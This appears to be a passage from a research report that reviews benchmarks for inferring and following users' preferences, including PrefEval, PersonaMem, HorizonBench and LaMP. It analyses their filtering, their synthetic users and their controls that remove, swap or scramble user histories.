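More recent work uses PrefEval mainly to compare memory systems, which select what to keep from a conversation and what to show the model later. In *Leto*, Chen and Paracha (2026) tested their own system and six others on 1,000 items with ten unrelated turns. With no memory of the conversation, accuracy was 1.4%, so generic answers almost never pass. With the entire conversation in its prompt, GPT-4o-mini scored only 3.3%. Ordinary retrieval reached 13.1%, the best competing system 44.2%, and Leto 60.5%.

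Chen and Paracha also measure separately whether the preference reached the model and whether the model followed it. They count a preference as present if at least 40% of its main words appear in the text the memory system supplies. By that measure, it was present in 84% of Leto's prompts, and the model followed it in 64% of those cases. For the other memory systems, it was present in 12% to 69% of prompts and followed in 32% to 56% of those. GPT-4o-mini nearly always ignored the preference when given the full conversation, even though it was always available. Leto writes a short profile of the user and includes it in every prompt, which makes the preference much harder to overlook. The profile may have much the same effect as the 2025 reminder.

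That could also explain why retrieval did so much worse here than in 2025, if Chen and Paracha's version lacked the instruction to follow any preferences it found. The models also differ, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

*Learning What to Share and What to Personalize* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the classification task with 50 unrelated turns. Its system, HiPS, reads a conversation in chunks and learns rules for what to keep in its notes. Most of the methods, including HiPS, used the small model Qwen2.5-7B, but MemSkill used a larger one.

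| Method | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation in the prompt | 32.4% | 25.9% |
| Retrieval | 47.4% | 32.4% |
| Mem0 | 57.6% | 46.4% |
| MemSkill | 82.6% | 68.4% |
| HiPS | 89.2% | 69.4% |

With the full conversation, the score on implicit preferences is barely above chance. HiPS scores far higher on both explicit and implicit preferences, but the gap between the two is about 20 points, compared with 6.5 for the full conversation, possibly because a note-taking system must select what to keep before it receives the question. "I can't eat gluten" is obviously worth recording, while a decision to have salad for lunch is easy to discard. Han and colleagues don't specify which implicit form they used, so some of the implicit items may also have contained a plain statement of the preference.

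In both papers, the researchers' own system performs best. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B are much weaker than the strongest models of 2026, so these results are better evidence about memory systems than about what current assistants can do.

### Does the choice reveal the reason?

The choice-based form comes closest to testing inference from behaviour. Zhao and colleagues built it by asking a model for four options, one that fits the preference and three that violate it. They did not require the options to be otherwise alike, and in the lunch example they aren't. Salad at a health food store is gluten-free, but it is also lighter and less starchy than pasta or a burger, so someone on a diet might choose it too. In this report's terms, the lunch is a small confounded history, with lightness as a possible spurious correlate.

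The wording removes much of that ambiguity. The assistant describes the salad bar as having many gluten-free choices, and after the user picks it, calls it "a great gluten-free choice". Under Zhao and colleagues' procedure, the assistant should not restate the preference at this point, but this reply nearly does, so a model can infer the preference from the label alone. The choice is slightly at odds with the planted preference, because a salad bar with "many" gluten-free choices presumably also serves some food with gluten.

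Other dialogues reveal the reason more directly. One user turns down three restaurants because they seem too spicy, and another would rather avoid anything with peanuts. These examples support the objection in *Towards Natural Personalization* that such preferences are nearly explicit. A dialogue about video games is less explicit. The user chooses *Horizon Zero Dawn* over *Undertale*, *Stardew Valley* and *Celeste*, saying only that the others don't appeal. The planted reason is a dislike of pixel art, although the user might equally want a big open world or be tired of indie games. However, the assistant has described all three rejected games as having pixel art, which strongly suggests the intended answer.

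Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a choice does not guarantee the preference inferred from it, but they consider the error acceptable because their strongest method reaches about 90% accuracy when few turns intervene. This accuracy shows that models can usually recover enough of the planted preference to satisfy the judge, but not that the choice rules out other explanations, because the final query does not require a model to distinguish between them. For example, a model might read the lunch as a wish for light food and recommend salad restaurants in Rome. If none of them conflicts with the gluten preference, the answer passes even though the model inferred the wrong reason. A query that tested the difference would have to offer options such as a steakhouse with a gluten-free kitchen and a light vegetable restaurant that uses wheat in every dish.

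Planting a preference makes some useful controls easy, because a researcher can change the preference and keep the rest of the conversation the same. In an example from *RPMem* (2026), the user wants materials for learning Python. The model suggested audiobooks when the planted preference was for materials accessible to people with impaired vision, and printed books when it was a dislike of recordings and videos. Its answer to an unrelated question about car rental stayed the same. This is good evidence that the preference affected the answer, though it is a single example and the user states the preference in both versions.

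A high PrefEval score in generation without a reminder is therefore strong evidence that a model can pick a preference out of unrelated conversation and act on it. *PairPref* (2026) notes that PrefEval does not test whether the model knows when to leave a preference out. A model can also score well without understanding the reason for a preference, even when the user gives one. In one example, the user refuses to use ride-sharing services because of safety and privacy concerns, then asks how to get around Chicago. An answer recommending a taxi app that records every journey would satisfy the judge because it avoids ride-sharing, but it would do nothing for the user's privacy.

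## PersonaMem and simulated people whose preferences are implied

PersonaMem builds the whole history around one simulated person, whereas PrefEval inserts a single preference among chats from unrelated people. PersonaMem's first two versions set the person's preferences before a language model writes the conversations, so the correct answers are known. The third version infers the preferences from records of real activity. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) also uses simulated users, and tests whether models detect that a preference has changed.

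### From a biography to a scored question

Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4o to generate the first PersonaMem, which they released in April 2025. The procedure has seven steps.

1. They take a persona of one to three sentences from PersonaHub, a large collection of machine-written biographies, and add demographic details.
2. GPT-4o writes a timeline of general life events that fit the persona, such as schooling and jobs.
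3. For each topic, such as food or travel, it writes a second timeline with the user's initial preferences, any later changes and the reason for each change. In one example, a fan of Italian food develops a gluten allergy and turns to other dishes.
4. It expands each stretch of the timeline into a conversation of 15 to 30 turns. Before writing a turn, GPT-4o must cite the event behind it, and afterwards it checks the conversation for events it left out. The finished history does not contain the citations.
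5. A program joins 10, 20 or 60 conversations into one history of up to a million tokens. It keeps conversations on the same topic in order and adds a few short exchanges that reveal no preference, such as programming questions.
6. The pipeline writes a query for a particular date, along with four possible replies. Suppose the user mentions having eaten at an Italian restaurant yesterday. The right reply fits what the timeline says about the user on that date, while the wrong ones sound reasonable but use outdated or irrelevant information.
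7. Jiang and colleagues discard every question that a model answers correctly without the history.

The timeline therefore serves as the answer key. It also makes the benchmark cheap to extend, at about $2 per persona and topic, because conversations on different topics can be arranged in many orders. Jiang and colleagues made over 180 histories and about 6,000 queries from just 20 invented personas, so the benchmark covers much less human variety than its size suggests.

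Three annotators checked 90 of the queries. They judged the designated reply correct in 97.8% of cases and the best available in 90.0%, so a perfect model might score somewhat below 100%.

### Recalling a reason and using it

The seven query types differ greatly in difficulty. The table gives the average accuracy of 15 models that read histories of about 128,000 tokens. Random guessing would score 25%.

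| Query type | What the right reply does | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Revisit the reason for a change | Asks about the allergy that turned the user away from Italian food | 72% |
| Track a preference over time | Notes that the user once disliked cooking classes and later took an interest | 62% |
| Recall a fact | Brings up playlists with a user who once shared one | 46% |
| Acknowledge the latest preference | Remembers that the user now prefers Mediterranean food | 43% |
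| Recommend something suitable | Suggests a Mediterranean diet to a user who wants a healthier life | 43% |
| Apply a reason to a new topic | Suggests scheduled meal deliveries to someone who likes a fixed yoga timetable | 36% |
| Suggest something new | Names a restaurant the user hasn't tried | 18% |

GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 1.5 Flash had the highest overall score, 52%. Models that reason at length before answering, such as o1, had no advantage.

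The models were twice as good at recalling why a preference had changed as at applying a reason to a new topic. Some of this gap may arise because the wrong replies differ between query types and are harder to rule out in some than in others. The gap still fits the PrefEval results, in which models often failed to use a preference they had available. The models scored 18% on new suggestions, which is below chance, perhaps because they tend to choose replies that match something in the history, and here the user has asked for something that isn't in it.

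During the test, the models also see the user's name, age, gender identity, racial identity and occupation. The filter in step 7 removes questions that a model can answer without any context. If the filter withheld these details too, as Jiang and colleagues' description suggests, it would have kept questions that a model can answer from the user's demographic group without reading the conversations.

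### Preferences that come up during other tasks

In the first version, users mostly state what they like. For PersonaMem-v2, released in December 2025, Jiang and colleagues had GPT-5 write 1,000 personas with more than 20,000 preferences in total, most of which the users only imply. GPT-5 turns each preference into a conversation of two to six turns about some other task, such as translating a message or discussing a photo. Each history contains about 32,000 tokens of these conversations. A longer version adds coding and mathematics dialogues to reach 128,000 tokens.

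The histories also include misleading evidence. Some users paste in messages that somebody else wrote, invent a situation to see what the chatbot can do, or ask it to forget a preference. A model that treats every remark as a fact about the user will get these cases wrong.

GPT-5 then writes the test questions and checks them, with several votes on each check. A question survives only if it meets four conditions:

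- A chatbot cannot answer it correctly without the conversation history.
- The right option reflects the user's true preference.
- None of the wrong options does.
- The text is natural and free of leftovers from the generation process.

About 30% of the questions passed. The first condition removes questions that can be answered correctly without the history, for example because one reply is more detailed than the others. A correct answer is therefore better evidence that the model used the history, though another model may still answer correctly from a clue that GPT-5 missed.

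The frontier models that Jiang and colleagues tested, all from OpenAI, scored between 37% and 48%. They did about as well with histories of 128,000 tokens as with histories of 32,000. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models have more difficulty interpreting the evidence than finding it in a long history. The comparison only partly supports this, because the extra material is code and mathematics, which is easy to tell apart from personal conversations. A history with four times as many personal conversations could be harder.

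Other results do suggest that the models have trouble interpreting preferences. On average, they answered 42.1% of questions about the user's own preferences correctly, but 17.5% of questions that required distinguishing the user's preferences from someone else's. They were also less accurate on preferences that had changed or that contradicted stereotypes about the user's background.

### A small model trained on the same kind of user

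Jiang and colleagues also wrote 18,000 training questions about other personas and used them to train Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model. They first trained it briefly to imitate good answers, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model produced eight answers to each question and was rewarded for those that fit the user. It scored 53.8% on the multiple-choice test, compared with 45.6% for GPT-5-Chat.

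A second version keeps written notes. It reads the history in chunks of up to 5,000 tokens and rewrites its notes after each one:

M_i = f(C_i, M_{i−1}), then ŷ = f(M_T, q).

Here C_i is the current chunk, M_i is the updated notes, and f is the language model, which answers the query q from the final notes, M_T. The notes are limited to 2,048 tokens, and the model writes them before it receives the query, so it must predict what will matter later. This version scored 55.2%, the best result in the paper, although the model doesn't have the full history when it answers.

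It is impressive that a small model can beat GPT-5 here, but there are two possible explanations. Training may have taught the model to infer implied preferences in general. It may also have taught the model how this pipeline hides preferences in emails and words the right reply, since GPT-5 wrote both the training and test questions. Some of what the model learned was certainly narrow, because a version trained only on multiple-choice questions did 13.1% worse on open-ended ones. Copies of GPT-5-Chat also gave both the training rewards and the final scores on open-ended questions. Testing the model on users from a different generator would help separate the two explanations.

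### Working backwards from real activity

For PersonaMem-v3, released in August 2026, Jiang and colleagues reversed the order of construction. They started with the 200 pooled, resampled users described earlier and over a million social-media events from a 30-day period. Each event consists of a few hashtags, a time and a signal such as a like or a skip. Nearly 64% of the events are skips.

For each event other than a skip, GPT-5.5 generates up to three preferences that could explain it. The pipeline keeps the preferences that enough other events support, and counts skips only when the user repeatedly skips similar posts. GPT-5.5 then generates a biography, a writing style and matching activity for six services: Instagram, Facebook, Threads, a chatbot, an AI companion and a calendar. The resulting histories average about 400,000 tokens.

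The answer key is therefore GPT-5.5's interpretation of what people did, and a model can be marked wrong for reaching a different but equally reasonable one. Jiang and colleagues try to limit this problem when inferring a user's deeper motives by making GPT-5.5 choose an explanation from a fixed list, which includes passing trends, mood, habitual scrolling and what the platform's algorithm happened to show. They also add decoy preferences to test whether the model agrees too easily. These checks address spurious correlates more directly than anything in the first two versions. But GPT-5.5 still relies on the same records, which often don't show whether a person was interested in something or merely exposed to it.

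The benchmark has 27 tasks. Some ask for an ordinary chatbot reply or a ranking of posts, while others test whether an agent can write in the user's voice or decide that it should say nothing. Jiang and colleagues tried eight combinations of a model and a way of reading the history. The best overall was Claude Opus 4.8, searching the files with Claude Code, at 53.7%. GPT-5.5 scored 53.4% with the full history in its prompt. The overall scores hide large differences between tasks:

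| Task | Range of scores |
|---|---|
| Not returning to the same preference in every chatbot reply | 80.5–98.2% |
| Dropping a short-term preference that has expired | 56.9–79.7% |
| Serving a deeper motive in a chatbot reply | 41.9–65.5% |
| Ranking posts for the user's feed | 25.2–35.3% |
| Recommending posts that suit a deeper motive | 5.8–24.2% |
| Warning the user about a likely mistake | 8.3–12.5% |

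The ranking task is the closest to LaMP and BehaviorBench, because the correct answer is an action recorded in the data. The model sees 16 posts and must rank first the one the user soon engaged with. Its score depends on how high it ranks that post in its top five. People's scrolling is hard to predict, and because the records are pooled, the next action may come from a different person than much of the earlier evidence. The low scores therefore do not reliably measure how badly models infer preferences.

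The best scores on all three versions of PersonaMem are close to 50%. Models may still have improved between 2025 and 2026, because each version has different tasks and its developers designed it to be difficult for the models of its time.

### HorizonBench and preferences that change

People's preferences can change without them saying so. Li and colleagues simulate 360 users over six months, with about 4,300 conversation turns per user. Their generator stores each user's preferences in a graph that links related ones, so a single life event can change two to five preferences together. The conversation that mentions the event doesn't state the new preferences, though in many histories later conversations do express them.

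In one example, a restaurant owner in Philadelphia asks for support after a breakup and says that she likes stories and imagery. Several life events follow, and the generator changes her preference to step-by-step plans. In December she is nervous about a radio debate and asks for a confidence boost. The model must choose among five replies. The correct one gives her three steps for the next day. Another tells a cinematic story about her walk to City Hall, which she would have liked in September. The rest offer reflective questions, quick tips or sympathy.

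Including a reply that fits the user's old preference makes errors more informative. A model that never inferred the preference might choose any wrong reply, while one that inferred it but missed the change should choose the outdated one.

The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the 4,245 questions correctly. All 25 did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but by only 2.7 points on average. When models were wrong about a changed preference, they chose the reply that fit the old one 29.2% of the time, compared with 25% if they had spread their errors evenly over the four wrong replies. This small excess comes mainly from the questions that OpenAI's o3 generated, where the rate was 38.2%. On questions from the other two generators, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, it was 25.7% and 24.6%.

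A smaller experiment with newer models gives stronger evidence. For 200 questions, Li and colleagues cut each history down to the relevant conversations, about 5,300 tokens, and added one sentence in which the user states the new preference.

| What the model reads | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| The full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
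| The relevant conversations and the added sentence | 49.0% | 69.0% |

Shortening the history did not help either model, so finding the passages was not the main obstacle. Adding a sentence that stated the change did help, while adding an irrelevant sentence in the same place made no clear difference. The models had evidently failed to infer at least some of the changes.

Retrieval had worked well on PrefEval, but here it lowered accuracy. When Claude Opus 4.5 read ten turns that matched the words of the query, its accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to 42.2%. The search found the conversation about the life event in 18.5% of cases, less often than random selection would have (22.1%). The query and that conversation can have few words in common, as when a user asks for confidence before a debate and the life event was a restaurant fire.

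To decide how often preferences should change, Li and colleagues surveyed 160 people over 13 weeks. Participants named an event they were planning and rated six preferences it might affect, once before the event and again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale, so the generator gives each life event a 15% chance of changing preferences. But 59% of HorizonBench's test questions concern preferences that have changed. An assistant that expected no large change after a life event would usually be right by the survey's measure, but it would get many of the benchmark's questions wrong.

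### Below chance after filtering

Ten of the 25 models scored below 20% on HorizonBench, the rate for random guessing among five replies. GPT-5 scored 13.5%. The below-chance scores result from how Li and colleagues selected the questions, so they are not evidence that reading the history made these models worse than a guess.

Five models tried to answer each candidate question: GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. They saw the current conversation, and possibly a few earlier ones, but not the full history. A question was kept only if all five got it wrong. Of 45,006 candidates, 4,245 (9.4%) were kept.

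If the five had guessed independently, about a third of the questions would have passed, since (4/5)⁵ ≈ 0.33. Only 9.4% did, so the right reply was often recognizable from the conversation at hand. If all five were equally accurate and made independent errors, that pass rate would mean each answered about 38% of the questions correctly without the full history.

Suppose a model answers 100 candidate questions without using the history, picking whichever reply sounds best, and gets 38 right. If it is one of the filter models, the filter removes those 38 questions, and the model scores zero on the rest. Random guessing among five replies would score about 20%. If the model then gets 15% right using the history, it has gained 15 points but still scores below chance.

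Li and colleagues tested 25 models, including four of the filter models. With the full history, o4-mini scored 15.3%, GPT-4.1 19.5%, Claude Haiku 4.5 23.0% and Gemini 3 Flash 25.8%. Each had necessarily scored zero on the same questions during filtering. Some of the improvement may be luck, because a model's answers vary between runs, but comparing these scores with 20% understates how much the history helped.

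The appropriate baseline also differs between models. Without the history, a model that tends to choose the same replies as the filter models would score close to zero, while one that chooses differently could score above 20%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can push accuracy below chance, so they also rely on the comparison between changed and unchanged preferences. Running every model on the final questions with and without the history, and reporting the difference, would address the problem more directly.

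The scores depend heavily on how strict the filter is. When Li and colleagues loosened it to keep questions that at least three of the five models got wrong, average accuracy was 38.9%, compared with 26.3% on the main set. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 73.7%, and only four models remained below 20%, none by much more than a point. The 52.8% is therefore a score on deliberately difficult questions, not an estimate of how often an assistant would satisfy its users. PersonaMem's filters raise the same problem for its 25% baseline.

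Strict filtering also makes a faulty question more likely than a sound one to survive, because good models tend to disagree with a wrong answer key. Li and colleagues checked 60 questions by giving three annotators the old preference and the user's side of the conversation about the life event. A majority of the annotators chose the designated new preference on 86.7% of the questions. But faulty questions don't explain most of the low scores. The 25 models averaged only 29.9% on the 42 questions where all three annotators agreed with the key.

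### The generator's own associations

Simulation gives researchers more control than real records do. In HorizonBench, researchers could add one sentence to a history and measure its effect because they knew which preference had changed, when, and in which conversations it came up. This would not be possible with LaMP's film tags. PersonaMem-v2 could also include health problems and accidental disclosures of private information without exposing a real person.

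The drawback of simulating users is that a language model determines how their preferences appear in conversation. When GPT-5 writes an email that implies a love of hiking, it includes what it predicts a hiker would mention. Real hikers may never bring up hiking with a chatbot, or may mention a trail only for an unrelated reason, such as a cousin's wedding nearby. Simulated users may also express their preferences more consistently than people do.

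The same model writes the wrong options, so they reflect its guess at what somebody else would want. A model with similar associations may find them easy to rule out. HorizonBench found no sign that models do better on questions from their own family. Claude models scored 4.8 points lower on questions generated by Claude Sonnet 4.5 than on the others, and OpenAI models scored 2.6 points lower on o3's. The filter may have contributed to this, since it removed questions that two Claude and two OpenAI models could answer from the immediate context. But the choice of generator still greatly affects how well some models appear to follow a user's preferences. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 55.1% of o3's questions correctly and 23.3% of Gemini 3 Flash's.

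Language models also do most of the quality control. In PersonaMem-v3, GPT-5.5 approved an average of 96.6% of the finished material across 14 checks, and Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with its verdicts 89.1% of the time. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that the checks don't depend on one judge. The agreement makes arbitrary verdicts less likely, but two models trained on similar text could agree because they share an assumption about people.

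Filtering out questions that a model can answer without the history doesn't solve this problem, because the generator's associations are in the history too. A model asked to imply that a user likes quiet hotels may also make her fond of libraries, gardening and early nights. Another model could then pick the quiet hotel because she sounds like a quiet person, without using the remark that was supposed to reveal the preference. The question would still pass the filter, because the answer depends on the history.

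## What removing, swapping or scrambling the history shows

PersonaMem discards questions that a model can answer without the user's history. This is one use of a *no-history control*, in which a model takes the same test without the history. In a *wrong-user control*, the model reads another person's history instead. Researchers can also scramble part of the user's own history. These controls change the model's input while the question and the right answer stay the same, so a consistent change in score must come from the change in input. But most of them change several things at once, so we can't tell from a lower score which change caused it.

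| Control | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the history at test time | The question and the trained model | The model loses the user's records and faces an input unlike those in its training |
| Train another model without history | The question and the training method | The model never has the records and learns to work without them |
| Swap in a random user's history | The question and the trained model | The person, along with the topics, style and preferences in the history |
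| Swap in a similar history | The question, the trained model and most of the topics | The person, and any differences that the matching missed |
| Scramble the user's ratings | The question, the model, the rated items and the overall set of ratings | Which rating belongs to which item |

### Removing the whole history

Romanova and colleagues tried most of these controls on the older LaMP-2 task, in which a model sorts a writer's article into one of 15 news categories. They left the language model Qwen2.5-3B unchanged and trained smaller networks to compress six of the writer's other articles into eight vectors, which the model receives along with the new article. They trained these networks three times and tested the system on 1,605 articles by 323 writers. Always choosing the most common category would score 47.6%.

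| History supplied | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
| Other users' articles, matched on category and text | 78.4% |
| Other users' articles, matched on text only | 78.2% |
| None, with a model trained without history | 77.1% |
| Only the categories of the user's own articles | 76.7% |
| A similar user's | 75.8% |
| None, with history removed only at test time | 74.5% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |
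| Only the categories of a random user's articles | 68.0% |

The table has two no-history controls, and they give different answers. Removing the history only at test time suggests that it is worth 4.8 points, while the comparison with a model trained without history puts the gain at 2.3 points. (These differences come from unrounded scores.)

The first figure is larger because the model always had a history during training. It learned to rely partly on the article and partly on the history, and may not have learned to use clues in the article that the history made unnecessary. A model trained without history, which had only the article to learn from, scores 2.6 points higher than the first model does with its history removed. More than half of the apparent gain therefore comes from testing the first model in a condition it never trained for.

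The 4.8 points measure how much this model depends on having a history, and the 2.3 points are a better estimate of how much accuracy the history adds. Neither figure shows that the model learned anything about what the writer wants.

Removing the history from the prompt is a fairer test for a general-purpose chatbot, which usually hasn't been trained on the task with histories. But its score can still change for reasons unrelated to preference. Romanova and colleagues added histories to the prompt without training the model on the task, and the average error on LaMP's product ratings rose from 0.745 stars without history to 1.032 with the user's own. Most of the increase came from answers that were not valid numbers, and the error barely changed among answers within the rating scale. Without checking the format, a researcher might have concluded that seeing the user's past ratings made the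 model worse at judging their tastes.

### Removing one record

Researchers can also delete a single record to see how much it matters. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When History Misleads*, give the example of a user who once watched a video about braised pork ribs and now asks for a quick vegetarian dinner. The video raises a three-hour beef stew in the recommendations and lowers the chickpea pasta the user wants. Deleting the video from the history changes the recommendations, but the video had been making them worse.

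They tested how common this is with recommenders built on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, masking 47,972 records one at a time. For each record, they measured how far the model's prediction moved and whether the record had raised or lowered the score of the item the user chose. The most influential record was hardly more likely than a random one to have raised that score. The difference was 0.24 percentage points for Llama and 0.42 for Gemma, and both confidence intervals included zero.

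Deleting a record can raise the right item's score without improving the recommendation, because the same deletion can raise a competing item's score even more. For requests where the right item had missed the top ten, Yin and colleagues deleted the record whose removal raised that item's score most. In 11.8% of cases for Llama and 16.7% for Gemma, the item's score still fell relative to that of a competitor near the cutoff. The deletion brought the item into the top ten in only 1.1% of cases for Llama and 1.5% for Gemma.

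### Swapping in a stranger's history

In the news experiment, giving the model a random user's history lowers accuracy by 10.1 points, from 79.4% to 69.2%. A model trained without any history scores 7.9 points higher than the model given a random history. Most of the drop is therefore harm from a misleading history, and only 2.3 points are a benefit of having the right one, so the drop is weaker evidence than its size suggests that the model has learned something about each writer.

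Topic accounts for much of that harm. Suppose a political reporter has written about a new budget, but the model receives six articles by a food writer. The history then suggests the wrong category, whatever the two writers prefer. Romanova and colleagues tested this by replacing the articles with their category labels alone. Scores with the user's own labels and with a random user's differed by 8.7 points, or 86% of the gap with full articles.

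The history also helps mainly when it contains the category the model has to predict. For the 850 articles whose category appeared among the writer's six earlier articles, removing the history at test time lowered accuracy by 9.7 points. For the other 755, removing it raised accuracy by 0.7 points. The model does more than count categories, though, since choosing the most common category among the six articles would score only 43.6%.

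A similar concern applies to the history swap in *Learning to Rank Explanations for Recommendation with Language Models* (Kabongo, 2026). The system reads a user's history and ranks statements from reviews by how well they explain the user's interest in a product. On Amazon toys, its ranking score (out of 100) was 30.6 with the user's own history, 18.3 with none and 17.4 with another user's. The order was the same for beauty products and Yelp businesses. Kabongo concludes that the system relies strongly on user-specific histories. But the other user's history matched the original only in its number of interactions, so the products changed along with the user. The system was also not trained on empty histories, which may exaggerate the drop when the history is removed.

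### Using a more similar stranger

A fairer replacement would resemble the user's history in everything except whose it is. Romanova and colleagues first replaced each writer's history with that of another writer with similar articles, choosing the pairs to maximize overall similarity. They then built composite histories from several people's articles. In the version closest to the original history, each replacement article has the same category as the one it replaces, and the six articles come from an average of 5.8 different people.

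The user's own history scores 10.1 points higher than a random user's, 3.6 higher than a similar user's, 1.2 higher than a composite matched on text, and 0.9 higher than a composite matched on both category and text. The last difference is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.1 to 1.8 points when the researchers resample both training runs and users, but −0.3 to 2.1 when they base it on the three runs alone. Both composites also score higher than the model trained without history, so a history that describes no real person can provide most of the benefit.

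The model may still have learned about preferences, because two people who write about the same subjects in similar ways may also have similar preferences. Close matching can therefore remove part of what we want to measure. A random swap avoids this problem but changes too much to isolate preferences. A composite also differs from a real history because several people wrote it, and it may be less coherent.

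The result does not seem to depend on compressing the histories. When Qwen2.5-3B was given the histories as ordinary text, without training on the task, it scored 66.2% with the user's own history, 63.9% with a similar user's, 60.7% with none and 58.3% with a random user's. The similar user's history again produced a good part of the gain that came from the user's own.

In *Less Is Personal*, Liu and colleagues use a finer version of this control, replacing one record at a time with another user's and keeping the rest of the profile fixed. The replacement matches the original on task, content, relevance to the request, length and, where possible, date. They credit the original record only if the complete profile also does better than no personalization. Without this second condition, a record could look valuable just because its replacement was harmful.

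### New users and familiar users

In the main news experiment, 314 of the 323 test writers also appear in the training data, so a model could learn to recognize a writer from their history and recall which categories that person usually writes in. To see how much this matters, Romanova and colleagues split the 323 writers into two groups, trained models on one group at a time, and tested them on both. The table gives the advantage of the user's own history in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

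| Compared with | Writers in the training data | New writers |
|---|---|---|
| History removed at test time | 3.7 [1.7, 5.6] | 0.8 [−0.7, 2.3] |
| A random user's history | 11.0 [8.0, 14.1] | 7.9 [5.4, 10.4] |
| A similar user's history | 3.2 [0.9, 5.7] | 0.65 [−1.1, 2.2] |
| Composite matched on category and text | −0.1 [−1.2, 1.0] | −0.4 [−1.5, 0.5] |

For new writers, the advantage of using their own history over a similar user's could be zero or as much as two points, so the experiment doesn't settle whether the right person's history helps. These models also trained on only half the writers, which may have made them worse at learning from anyone's history. But swapping in a random user's history lowers the score for new writers by nearly eight points, even though the evidence that their own histories help at all is weak. Running only the random swap would therefore give a very different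 impression of how much the right person's history matters.

Another experiment shows that a model can depend on a history that isn't the user's. The researchers assigned each writer a similar writer's history and kept that pairing throughout training. Accuracy was 78.9%, almost the same as with the correct histories, but fell to 76.1% when the models were then given the writers' own histories. The models may have learned to use the assigned history to identify the writer, or they may have adapted to the kind of articles in it.

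On LaMP's current film-tagging task, the owner of the history made little difference. A small trial with new users gave these results:

- The user's own history: 50.0%
- A similar user's: 50.1%
- A composite from several users: 50.3%
- A random user's: 49.6%
- History removed at test time: 45.1%

Including a history raised the score by about five points, regardless of whose it was. This fits the earlier finding that a text classifier with no user history scored nearly as well as the best personalized model on film tags. However, the trial used one training run and had no model trained without history, so the five points may be an overestimate.

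On the four other LaMP tasks they tried, Romanova and colleagues found no clear difference between using the user's own history, a random user's history and no history. Citation accuracy was 67.1% with the user's own history, 67.0% with a random user's and 67.6% with none. Salemi and colleagues had improved citation accuracy by more than 20 points using retrieved papers, so the lack of difference is probably due more to the newer system than to the task. That system compresses six records into eight vectors, which may lose the details that identify a researcher's field.

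### Scrambling ratings within one history

Swapping histories is a poor way to study ratings, because a stranger may rate more generously or harshly than the user. Knowing how generously a user rates can be enough for a model to score well, as in LaMP's rating task. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) describes a model trained to predict ratings from a written user profile. The model could minimize its error by combining how generously the user rates with how highly people rate the item. When it ranked an item the user had liked against 99 others the user had never interacted with, it scored 0.542 at best. Ranking the items by popularity, with no information about the user, scored 0.697.

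Gupta (2026), in *A Controlled Audit of Personal AI Memory for Rating Prediction*, separates the two kinds of information by shuffling ratings within a single user's history. Let the history of user u be

H_u = {(i_j, x_j, y_j)}, for j = 1, …, m,

where i_j is an item, x_j its attributes and y_j the user's rating. The scrambled version is

H_u^π = {(i_j, x_j, y_π(j))},

where π is a random reordering of the positions. The model still sees the same items and the same ratings, in a prompt of the same length, but many of the ratings are now attached to the wrong items. The measure of interest is

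A = average over users of [L_u(H_u^π) − L_u(H_u)],

where L_u is the model's average error, in stars, on new items for user u. If A is positive, the correct pairing of items and ratings helped the model.

Gupta uses a small example to show why a comparison with no history is insufficient. A user's rating is

y = 3 + a + bx.

Here a is 1 for a generous user and −1 for a harsh one. The attribute x is 1 or −1, equally often, and b is ½ or −½. For example, x could be 1 for coats with a hood and −1 for coats without. A generous user who likes hoods would then give hooded coats 4.5 stars and the others 3.5.

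A model without history predicts 3 for every coat. Its errors are 1.5 and 0.5, so its average squared error is (2.25 + 0.25)/2 = 1.25. A model that uses only the user's average rating predicts 4 every time and is always off by 0.5, so its average squared error is 0.25. Using the history this way cuts the error by 80%, but every coat gets the same predicted rating, so the predictions don't show which one the user would prefer. Scrambling the ratings doesn't change their average, so this model's predictions stay the same and A is zero.

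The main experiment uses two public datasets, with 200 users from each. In Coat, people rated 24 coats they had chosen themselves and 16 assigned at random. Random assignment reduces the bias that arises because people tend to rate things they expect to like. For each MovieLens user, Gupta takes 24 past film ratings as the history and 16 others as the test. The models see each coat's listed attributes but only the genres of each film. The table shows the average error in stars. The intervals are wider than ordinary 95% intervals because they allow for ten comparisons.

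| Data and model | No history | Own history | Scrambled ratings | Increase from scrambling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coat, Qwen3-4B | 1.694 | 1.074 | 1.218 | 0.144 [0.072, 0.215] |
| Coat, Phi-4 | 1.236 | 0.910 | 1.115 | 0.205 [0.119, 0.295] |
| MovieLens, Qwen3-4B | 1.029 | 0.937 | 0.957 | 0.020 [−0.022, 0.062] |
| MovieLens, Phi-4 | 0.986 | 0.921 | 0.950 | 0.029 [−0.011, 0.069] |

On Coat, both models clearly use information about which coats received which ratings. But when the ratings are scrambled, Qwen3-4B still keeps about three-quarters of the improvement it gets from having a history. Without a history, it overestimates ratings by 1.4 stars on average and does worse than a program that always answers 3, so much of the improvement comes from correcting its poor default guesses. Phi-4 keeps only about a third of its improvement when the ratings are scrambled, so its results are better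 evidence that a model can learn from which coat received which rating.

The MovieLens results are inconclusive because both intervals include zero. This may be because genres describe a film much less fully than the Coat attributes describe a coat. A simple linear model fitted to each user's history shows the same pattern, with scrambling adding 0.215 to its error on Coat and only 0.019 on MovieLens. Predicting the user's median rating for every film gives an error of 0.817, lower than either language model's error with the full history.

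Format also affects the no-history column here. Phi-4 gave invalid answers for 59 of the 200 MovieLens users when it had no history, but for only one user with the real history and one with the scrambled history. The experiment replaces each invalid answer with a rating of 3 for every item, so the comparison between real and scrambled histories is more reliable than the comparison with no history.

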